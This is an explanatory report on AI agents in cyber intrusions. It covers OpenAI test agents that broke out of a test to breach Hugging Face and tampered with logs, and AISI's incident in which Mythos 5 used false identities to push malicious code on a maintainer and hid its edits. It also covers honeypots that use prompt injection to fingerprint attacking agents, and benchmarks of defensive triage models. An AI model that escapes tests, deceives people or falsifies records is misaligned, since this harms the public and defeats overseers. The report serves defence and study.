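OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different set of records. Either way, the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, so a careful reader could have become suspicious. Defenders may be less able to trust a log when the agent it describes has a reason to alter it.

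The review has several other limits. It covered almost only 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the reviewers say they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the intrusion, read most of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

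### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards around its public products would have detected the intrusion. It bases this on checks it carried out afterwards:

- The filters that screen customers' requests would have flagged the agents' high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe.
- In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its public products.
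- A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

Since July, OpenAI has introduced monitoring software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It also says this software would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These claims are plausible. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the filters, but they think the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. They also found that the agents wrote openly about cheating, which is the kind of evidence a monitor of written reasoning relies on. But OpenAI ran the checks itself, after it knew what to look for. It does not say how many false alarms the same systems would have raised across its ordinary research, which matters a great deal to the people who would have to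 respond to them.

The production filters are also of limited use during testing. If they work, that would be reassuring about ordinary customers' use of Sol, but testers will still need models without them.

Detection worked on 27 June. A tool raised the alarm and people linked it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A better monitor would have helped only if its alert had led to a different decision. OpenAI's most relevant change may therefore be its rule that staff paged by a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders in June could have let the run continue only by showing that it was harmless. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

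### The AISI incident

Other testers found similar behaviour that summer. Anthropic identified four incidents in which it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. By late summer METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The case that most directly involved real people happened at AISI, days after OpenAI's disclosure.

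AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. It did 122 runs in all, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so they could reach outside systems without having to escape from anything.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 21 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new Mythos 5 run would go wrong, because most of the acts belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

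In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

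The agents had been active since 25 July, but AISI did not discover the problem until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system watching the test for out-of-bounds behaviour as it happened, and noticed this traffic only because it would have looked odd from any machine. After the alert, the testing team began reviewing the run within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped every related run within an hour.

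### What the replays showed and what AISI changed

AISI initially could not tell whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its instructions may also have encouraged the agents to misbehave. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym had a similar effect. But seemingly impossible tasks cannot fully explain the misbehaviour in AISI's tests, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

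AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published in October 2026. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. These results weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it didn't know that real people were involved or that it could hurt them. They don't fully rule out that explanation, since a model may treat a statement that the target is real as part of a fictional scenario.

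Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold in a situation they believed was real. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called Mythos 5's original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not excuse it as confusion about a test.

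AISI has changed how it runs these tests. Testers must now justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding controls to limit which outside systems an agent can reach from its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-bounds action during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It is auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

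## Can defenders tell an AI attacker from a human one?

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose models they used until OpenAI contacted it four days later. A security team may detect an intruder without knowing whether it is an AI agent, or recognise an agent without knowing which model it uses.

### What the victim can see

The victim's telemetry shows the requests and commands that reach its machines and when they arrive, but not the attacker's prompts, the model's reasoning or what the agent does on the attacker's own computer. Investigators who name the model have usually obtained some of this missing information. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's conversations because they took place on its service. In another campaign, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and the Hermes harness from files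 the attacker had left exposed (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, *Say Shibboleth*, 2026).

Sometimes an agent leaves obvious traces. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated a ten-hour intrusion in which agents passed notes to one another in files and several AI models were called at once. The attacker had told the agent to leave the victim an 80-page audit of its security. More often the evidence is ambiguous. In the campaigns described in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), agents left distinct traces but used standard tools, so a list of the programs involved would not have exposed them. An attacker with a stolen cloud password is even harder to classify because, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out, such an attacker makes the same requests as a developer or an automated process.

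*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that some agents label their own work by putting words such as "pentest" and "recon", along with rising task numbers, into the names of things they create. McCarthy and Ramati's employer, the cloud security company Wiz, used the task numbers and other clues to link attacks on more than a dozen organisations to one campaign in October and November 2026.

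The labels that visitors use to identify themselves are convenient evidence but not very reliable, since whoever sends a request chooses the text in it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots trying stolen passwords at one online marketplace passed as AI agents in 414,210 visits. It also describes a real AI agent that passed as an ordinary desktop browser elsewhere.

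### Sysdig's two-minute database theft

On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into a programming notebook left reachable from the internet. The attacker took two cloud credentials from it, used them to fetch a login key, and used the key to enter a gateway server that led to an internal database. The attacker then copied the database's contents in less than two minutes. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, calls this the first agent-driven intrusion that his team at the security company Sysdig had captured. He says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs to about 69 minutes.

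Clark accepts that a good script could account for the speed and the many simultaneous connections. What matters to him is whether somebody had written the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack. He offers four signs of a model at work:

| Sign | What Sysdig recorded | Would a script explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | The attacker picked out promising tables in a database that nothing on the server identified | Partly, because a script can search a list of tables for likely names |
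| A stray planning note | Among the commands was a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do" | Yes, if the comment was already in the script, though it sounds like a decision still being made |
| Output arranged for a machine | The commands put markers between results and limited their length | Yes, because careful programmers do this too |
| Reuse of results | The attacker found a password in a file and used it in later commands | Yes, if the script's author had written code to extract it |

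The attacker sent a block of commands roughly every ten seconds, from six network addresses, with the same key, so it is unlikely that a person was typing them.

A script is harder to rule out. Clark's argument from improvisation is weaker than he suggests, because the attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the one that held credentials, so the choice didn't have to be a guess. He also doesn't consider that a model could have written the script in advance, which might have produced the same chatty comment and tidy output with no agent running during the attack.

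Still, such a script would have needed code for each of these situations, on a network its author apparently didn't know, so an agent is the simpler explanation for the two minutes on the gateway server. It is less certain that an agent did the rest. Clark claims only that an agent was used after the break-in, and he thinks the attacker may have moved the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another before using them. He gives the length of that pause as 48 minutes in one place and four in another, and either would have given a person time to move the credentials.

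### Elastic and the 141 milliseconds

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. Elastic, which sells search and security software, attributes the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for penetration testing.

The burst of requests in the title is rather poor evidence of an AI attacker. A request left every two and a half milliseconds, but a model normally takes seconds to read a response and write the next command, so no model can have chosen these requests one at a time. An ordinary program sent them, and a person could have started it as easily as an agent. The ten-second rhythm in Sysdig's case fits a model much better.

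The 16 days of activity don't show whether the attacker was an AI either, since a person, a scheduled script or an agent could all stay active that long. The link to CyberStrikeAI is better evidence, because people use that tool to run AI agents. If Elastic has identified the tool correctly, an agent was probably involved at some point, though not necessarily in every step.

Defenders can't tell who carried out an attack just from the tool used. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers a separate set of attacks that used the same software. The security company ThreatBook later withdrew the open-source version because of such abuse, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). ARTEX, the framework in the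 FBI's warning, has hundreds of modified copies, and McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all ARTEX activity as the work of one group.

### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender sets up for attackers to find. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any contact is suspicious. That helps to reveal an intruder, but the intruder could be a person, a script or an AI agent. To identify the agents, the defender needs a test that they respond to differently from people and scripts.

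Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, built an early version in 2024. Reworr and Volkov added instructions for language models to a decoy server, a technique called prompt injection, and timed the responses. A script could not follow the instructions, and a person would take longer than a model to respond. In about three months the server recorded roughly eight million attack attempts, eight of them from possible AI agents. Those counts predate every intrusion by AI agents described above, so they don't show how common agents are now. They also exclude any agent that ignored the instructions.

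Newer models recognise this approach. Pasquini and colleagues tried a published prompt injection in 30 runs with five models and never obtained a model's true name. The agents recognised the instruction as an injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could analyse, the agent went on to call the machine a trap. The agents also sent 27 replies that were either empty or gave a false name. These replies don't identify the model, but they suggest that a language model had read the instruction. Prompt injection may therefore still help to show that an attacker is an agent, though it risks revealing the decoy.

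### How *Say Shibboleth* identifies the model

Pasquini and colleagues do better by requiring the agent to identify itself to obtain something it is trying to get. Their paper's title comes from a biblical story in which the way people pronounced one word revealed where they were from.

In this threat model, the defender designs the decoy beforehand and sees only the requests and commands that reach it. The defender can't question the model or change the decoy during the attack. The decoy appears to hold valuable credentials. To collect them, the agent must state which model it runs on, as if this were a normal part of connecting. Some decoys also require it to write short texts, such as a log entry or a risk assessment.

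Agents gave a model name in 95 percent of runs, but only about half of all the names they sent were correct. Many of the others belonged to retired models or were placeholders. The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on it. This method identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for taking the first name sent.

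If an agent gives no usable name, the researchers try to identify the model from its writing. They break the text into sequences of two to five characters, calculate how often each occurs, and find the known model whose samples are most similar. Adding a new model requires only a few samples from it.

The main experiments covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and several from DeepSeek, in four harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Each agent got one of seven tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities or collecting data, worded in one of five ways. To see how well the method works on unfamiliar attackers, the researchers left one task or harness out of the writing samples and then tested on it. The ranges below are for the two decoys that collected both names and writing.

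| Evidence | Familiar conditions | Unseen task | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88–90% | 88–90% | 88–90% |
| Writing only | 45–54% | 36–54% | 41–51% |
| Both | 91–92% | 91–92% | 90–92% |

On a third decoy, which collected only names, the rule was right 84 percent of the time.

Identifying a model by its writing style is clearly more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about 7 percent of the time among 15 models. But it is still wrong about half the time or more, so it is a weak basis for accusing anyone. The method that combines writing style with the names agents give stays accurate on unseen tasks and harnesses, mainly because a stated name doesn't depend on either. Adding writing style improves on names alone by only two or three percentage points, so the combined method's accuracy of about 90 percent largely measures how often agents eventually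 give their real name.

The researchers tested this weakness by telling six models to give a false name, and accuracy fell from 95 to 8 percent. A revised rule that relied more on the agents' writing raised it to 79 percent, though conditions were easier because the agents all had the same task and the researchers already had writing samples from every model and harness.

Harnesses can also be told apart by how long they wait for a slow command, whether they run several commands at once, and how they alter passwords before showing them to the model. A fourth decoy checks for these differences, and it identified the right one of the four harnesses in 92 percent of runs. Three of the six errors came from visits of only four to six requests, which provided too little evidence. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to run in Claude Code, so the experiment can't fully separate that harness's behaviour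 from the model's.

Trace, which Pasquini and colleagues cite, has an even higher reported accuracy. It identified the right model family from shell commands in 98 percent of sessions, but it had only seven models to choose from and was tested in the same scenario that supplied its training data.

These percentages don't measure how likely a defender is to tell an agent from a human. Every attacker in the main *Say Shibboleth* experiments was an agent, with no people or ordinary scripts for comparison. If a person filled in one of the forms, the writing test would still return the model with the closest style. The experiments also included few of the strongest proprietary models, because many refused to carry out the attacks.

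A small trial on the open internet has recorded some real attempted attacks. In one, the decoy identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither was in the experiments, so the researchers had no samples to compare, and the agent presumably gave the names itself. This is encouraging for catching unfamiliar models, but nobody outside the attack can confirm that the names were true.

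### The company's own agents

Proof that an AI agent ran a command is weak evidence of an attack, because companies run many agents themselves. A programmer's coding assistant reads files, runs commands and contacts outside services with the programmer's access rights. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 10,000 developers' set-ups in which 43 percent ran at least two AI coding environments. Many such tools lack the IT department's approval, so the security team may not know they are in use.

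Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but connects to a non-AI service. They tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 simulated agents, three other AI programs and nine ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two detection rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checked whether a program was connecting to a known AI service, flagged none of the twins. It found every agent in most runs, but caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test is too small to rank detectors, but it shows fairly directly why behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent.

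The detector doesn't help much against an outside attacker. It works because the program that contacts the AI service runs on the company's own machine. In an outside attack, that program usually runs on the attacker's computer, and the victim sees only the resulting commands. If an attacker took over an employee's agent instead, the detector could find the agent but wouldn't show who was controlling it.

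Legitimate AI agents also add to the number of alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685 percent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 percent of them were noise. AI agents are becoming a normal explanation for odd activity, so an analyst can't treat evidence of an agent as a sign of an attack.

### When identification is useful

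Knowing which model the attacker used can help the victim warn the model's maker, which may be able to find and close the attacker's account. This works only if the attacker used the maker's service, not an open-weight model on their own computer.

Identifying the model also helps with attribution, which means establishing who was behind an attack, but mostly in combination with other evidence. Two attacks by the same model in the same harness may have nothing else in common, since thousands of people can use both. Wiz linked its cases through details much more specific than the name of a tool. Pasquini and colleagues hope to use a network of decoys to track which models attackers choose over time, so that defenders can test their systems against the same ones.

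Defenders seldom need to know whether an attacker is an AI to stop the attack. Wiz's general detection rules caught the activity that McCarthy and Ramati describe, and those rules didn't check whether an agent was behind it. Clark expects rules that look for a known sequence of commands to become less useful, because an agent can write a different sequence for each target. He recommends watching for what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading stored passwords or copying a database, which applies equally to people and scripts. At the hearing-aid company, isolating the compromised server at two in the morning would have protected the designs from a person, a script or an agent. Hugging Face cut off its intruders on 13 July, a week before it found out whose models they were.

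## How well do defensive models detect and investigate intrusions?

At the hearing-aid company, no analyst opened the alert about the two o'clock login until nine. A model could have opened it within seconds. It might then have identified the attack and isolated the server, or it might have misclassified the login as an administrator working late and closed the alert, so that no analyst would have checked it at nine.

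### From an alert to a decision

Ordinary software, rather than a defensive model, usually screens raw events, mostly by comparing them with signatures, which are written rules that describe known attacks. Tools such as Snort have used this method since 1998, and *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) finds that it is still at the core of modern products because it is accurate on known attacks and easy to understand. But it can't recognise an attack that nobody has described, and it judges events one at a time, so it can miss an intrusion whose steps each look harmless. Researchers have worked for more than twenty years on neural networks that would fill this gap, but companies still find them hard to use.

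A language model usually starts work once a rule has raised an alert. For the two o'clock login, it would go roughly like this:

1. The model reads the alert, which gives the account, the machine, the time and the rule.
2. It gathers context by searching the SIEM, for example to see whether this administrator has ever logged in from this server or at this hour.
3. It links related signals, such as the malformed request, the new scheduled job and the sudden contact with three hundred machines.
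4. It ranks the case against the others waiting for attention.
5. It closes the alert, passes it to a person with a summary, or acts by isolating the server.

Some newer models return a probability instead of text, which makes the last two steps easy to automate. Intezer, which sells AI triage, gives an example in *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (The Hacker News, 2026). A security team could automatically close an alert if the model puts the chance that it is harmless above 97 percent, escalate it if that chance is below 60 percent, and leave the rest to an analyst. At one developer's advertised price, screening 450,000 alerts a year would cost about $100, so cost is no longer a reason to screen only the severe alerts.

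The probability is only as reliable as the evidence used to estimate it. In 2025 Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 machines with active infections. On 51 percent of those, the endpoint software had already reported that it had dealt with the threat. A model that read only that report would have had good reason to close the alert, even though the machine was still infected.

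### Why most alerts are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) explains why even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a network generates a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches 99 percent of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its alerts are real. Harmless events outnumber hostile ones 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on them produces many false alarms.

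| Detector | Hostile events flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 100%, with 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, with 0.001% false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors like the one in the top row, when both must fire | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold raises the share of alerts that are real to about half, whereas catching every attack barely changes that share.

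The bottom row shows why linking signals helps so much. An alarm is 990 times more likely on a hostile event than on a harmless one (99 percent versus 0.1 percent), so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. The odds start at 1 to 100,000, and one alarm raises them to about 1 to 100. A second, independent alarm raises them to about 10 to 1.

The signals have to be independent. An administrator who moves files overnight could set off alerts for both an odd login and heavy file reading. If a tenth of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, about 100 false alarms remain and the share of alerts that are real falls to 9 percent. A model that finds the maintenance request behind both alerts can dismiss them together, which isn't possible by just counting alarms.

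Companies' own AI agents add to the number of alerts that defenders must sort through. Intezer reviewed 16.9 million alerts for an article in The Hacker News and found that about 73,000, or 0.43 percent, came from AI tools and agents. It classified most of these as noise, 5.8 percent as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safety checks switched off, and 0.02 percent, or about 15, as real attacks. A triage model that judged 99 percent of these alerts correctly would flag nearly all 15 attacks, along with roughly 730 alerts that were not attacks. Intezer has a commercial interest in making the number of alerts look large, and its count leaves out any attacks it failed to recognise.

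### Deciding which alerts are real

Models do well at triage when given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) introduces a test called SIABench, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two sets totalling 135 alerts and was also accurate on the real attacks. Real attacks made up half of one set and a seventh of the other, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the model didn't have to find it.

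The results were much worse when the model had to search for the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from a staged attack. The model investigated each alert using five common methods: a single quick pass, repeated searches, majority voting and two kinds of self-checking. The quick pass did best overall but missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, while the worst method missed 70.2 percent.

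Empty searches were a large part of the problem. With one method of repeated searching, GPT-4.1 closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned records. But a search may come back empty because the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Self-checking introduced more errors than it fixed. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

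Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a decision, the second argues against that decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third makes the final decision. To close an alert, the system needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a thorough search. With the same model, it missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

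More careful gathering of evidence seems to be the main reason for the improvement, and the debate between agents probably matters less. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6 percent of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system, although it raised more false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on this subset, so a company could run such a system without sending its logs to an AI developer.

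The 3.1 percent figure needs some caution because two kinds of website scan produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The other five came from scans for running services and attempts to gain administrator rights, and the system missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but the attempts to gain administrator rights were the step closest to real damage. But the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded attack, which had more varied steps.

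Base rates are a problem here too. In the main test, nearly one alert in five was real, and the system wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 percent. If only one alert in a thousand were real, an analyst would get about 12 false alarms for every real attack at the same error rates.

### Reconstructing an intrusion

Once a security team knows something is wrong, it needs to find out what the attacker reached and how to remove them. Early tests covered only parts of this work. CyberSOCEval, from 2025, tests whether a model can analyse malware and reason about threat reports. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, models that reason before answering had a smaller advantage on this test than in mathematics or coding. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) also tests whether a model can search for evidence, using 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's security tools. The best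 model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1.

Recent models score far higher on a comparable exercise. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, taken from a public competition run by Splunk, which makes log-analysis software. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points. But it probably remembered some answers, because the competition data dates from 2017 and Opus earned 50.0 percent when it saw only the questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family as Sol, provides better evidence of skill, since it scored 92.1 percent with the logs and 18.4 percent without them. For 23 of the 31 questions, however, the models also received the answers to earlier questions, which a real investigator would have to work out.

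Kassianik and colleagues also found that a larger budget improved investigation less than attack. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its investigation score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. On capture-the-flag attack tasks, the same model gained 10 percentage points when it could spend more than 80 cents per task. They conclude that an investigator benefits more from choosing the right search than from reasoning for longer. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining about 7 points on investigation from a larger budget and only about 3 on the attack tasks.

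Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), who work for the security vendor Legion Security, tested agents in *LEGION* on newly generated simulated companies so that the agents couldn't rely on remembered answers. One company had more than 300 employees and 600,000 events. They inserted 74 kinds of attack and gave each agent only a short alert. Agents running on GPT-5.5 came across 89 to 97 percent of the attack's events while searching, and their reports listed 82 to 88 percent of the attacker's network addresses, domains and similar indicators. But only 61 to 72 percent of the indicators they listed belonged to the attack, so a company that blocked everything on the list would also block some legitimate connections.

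The agents did clearly better than fixed playbooks written by experts, and tripling the amount of harmless but suspicious-looking activity barely affected their results. They struggled with attacks that did not obviously depart from normal behaviour. They found 37 to 76 percent of the events in an invoice fraud spread over several weeks, and 50 to 66 percent when a departing employee downloaded files with a valid password. Every case contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would report an attack at a company where none had happened. Amouyal and colleagues have not finished their comparison with human analysts, who may also find slow frauds difficult.

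Removing an intruder is harder still. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten machines after staged break-ins, along with alerts from a security product. The models had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4 percent across detection and planning. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning, by 34.7 points in GPT-5.5's case.

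No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. On average, the models scored 75.4 percent at identifying the intrusion but only 58.8 percent at finding what the attacker had left behind to keep access after a restart. A company that relied on a model's report might believe it had removed an attacker who could still get back in.

Models do worst when they have no alert to start from. Shahriar and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which Chona and colleagues asked agents to find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without any hints, and frontier models failed badly.

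Some of what defenders miss does not appear in their logs. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used records from an experiment in which security professionals attacked a simulated company for two days. A model received only the network records, with the contents of the traffic encrypted. It grouped the entries into actions and matched each action to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. The researchers compared the results with what a model had inferred from the attackers' notes.

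Precision was high, meaning that the model was usually right when it named one of the attacker's goals. Recall was lower and varied more, so the model missed many goals. Detection exceeded 90 percent for early, visible phases such as reconnaissance but fell sharply for later ones that took place inside machines, such as persistence. Much of that later activity never crosses the network, so even a better model would miss it unless the company also collected telemetry from the machines themselves.

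Even a full record of actions is not always enough for detection. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent frontier models more often got past monitors that could see only their actions.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

None of these investigation tests includes an attacker who is still active. Alias Robotics, a security company that develops its own defensive model, has run several contests in which AI agents attack and defend the same network at the same time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers achieved 41 to 100 percent of their objectives on undefended networks and 0 to 55 percent against an AI defender.

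| Network | Attacker alone | With Claude Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| Test networks of 6 and 30 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none against the best defence |
| Military intelligence scenario | Took all 16 machines | Took none |
| Company network | Took 11 of 13 machines | Took 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

On the company network, the researchers also tried Alias Robotics' smaller model as the defender. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, so a test of detection speed alone would have ranked it first. It also removed malware that Opus had left in place. But the attacker still took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model had failed to replace the stolen passwords and had locked itself out.

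In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more contests of about six hours each, in which Opus 4.6 attacked and the defender had a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 broke into the company network in all ten contests there and took over between 2 and 12 machines each time. On the military network, all ten contests ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The pattern was the same for both defending models.

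The network probably explains much of the difference. In earlier work by the same group, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade network but only 4 hours to take over a company one. Six hours might have been too short to take over the military network even with nobody defending it.

In an older set of contests, from *Cybersecurity AI*, the result depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence. Forty-six AI teams met in 23 matches of 15 minutes, and each team ran one attacking and one defending agent on Claude Sonnet 4. Attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 cases. Defenders did better on the loosest measure, fixing at least one flaw in 25 cases. They fixed a flaw and kept every service running in only 11 cases, and they also kept the intruder out in only 7. Neither of these last two figures differs significantly from the attackers' 13.

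Frontier models have advanced since these contests, and neither Mythos Preview nor Astra took part in any of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI defender would do against today's strongest attackers.

### Do fast attacks require AI defences?

Security companies often say that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can keep up. Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's web address (not the Hutchins of the kill-chain paper), rejects both claims. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that fast automated attacks are decades old. SQL Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".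 He argues that familiar defences stop even the fastest attacks without AI.

Hutchins is right about speed, but agents mainly add flexibility, since an agent can look for another way in when the first fails. He also thinks that most criminals have little use for generative AI because they can buy better tools ready-made. He wrote that in early September 2026, before the FBI's warning about ARTEX and Google's discovery of exploit_agent.

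Elastic supports part of his case. It matched the stages described in published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules it already offered customers. Some of these rules raise an alert when a program that processes data suddenly opens a command line. Others cover reading stored passwords, using them from an unfamiliar place, and connecting to unusual addresses. The rules detect the result of a step rather than a particular sequence of commands, as Clark of Sysdig recommends.

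But Elastic made this comparison after the event, using public descriptions and simulated data rather than Hugging Face's own telemetry. It does not claim that its rules would have caught everything the agents tried, and it sells the product that contains them. The comparison shows that the intrusion consisted largely of recognisable behaviour, but not that the rules would have stopped it.

Evidence on how well real monitoring detects attacks by AI models is mixed. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, frontier models attacked a copy of the institute's own cloud platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event,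 while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI is more useful to defenders for handling large volumes of data than for matching an attacker's speed. Its AI triage did not lead to action in time to prevent the damage, but its analysis agents made a huge log manageable afterwards. Elastic likewise recommends that customers use a language model to group related alerts, because an attack by agents can produce so many.

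The base-rate calculation suggests another use for AI, which is checking alerts before an automatic response acts on them. In the database theft that Sysdig recorded, the attacker copied everything in under two minutes, so only an automatic response could have interrupted the copying. An ordinary rule can isolate a server instantly without AI. But if only 1 percent of its alerts are real, it will respond to about a hundred harmless events for every hostile one, and few companies would tolerate the outages. Tsegai and colleagues' system took about 13 seconds to investigate an alert, which would leave time to check before isolating a machine, though it would still sometimes isolate the wrong one. The preventive measures that Hutchins favours avoid this problem when they remove the flaw an attacker would use, but no fix exists yet for a zero-day.

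## What can AI companies see and stop on their own services?

An attacker who uses a hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers, has to send every instruction through that maker. The hearing-aid company had to interpret an ambiguous login, but the company hosting the attacker's model would have had the instruction to find the designs, each command the model wrote and the output that came back.

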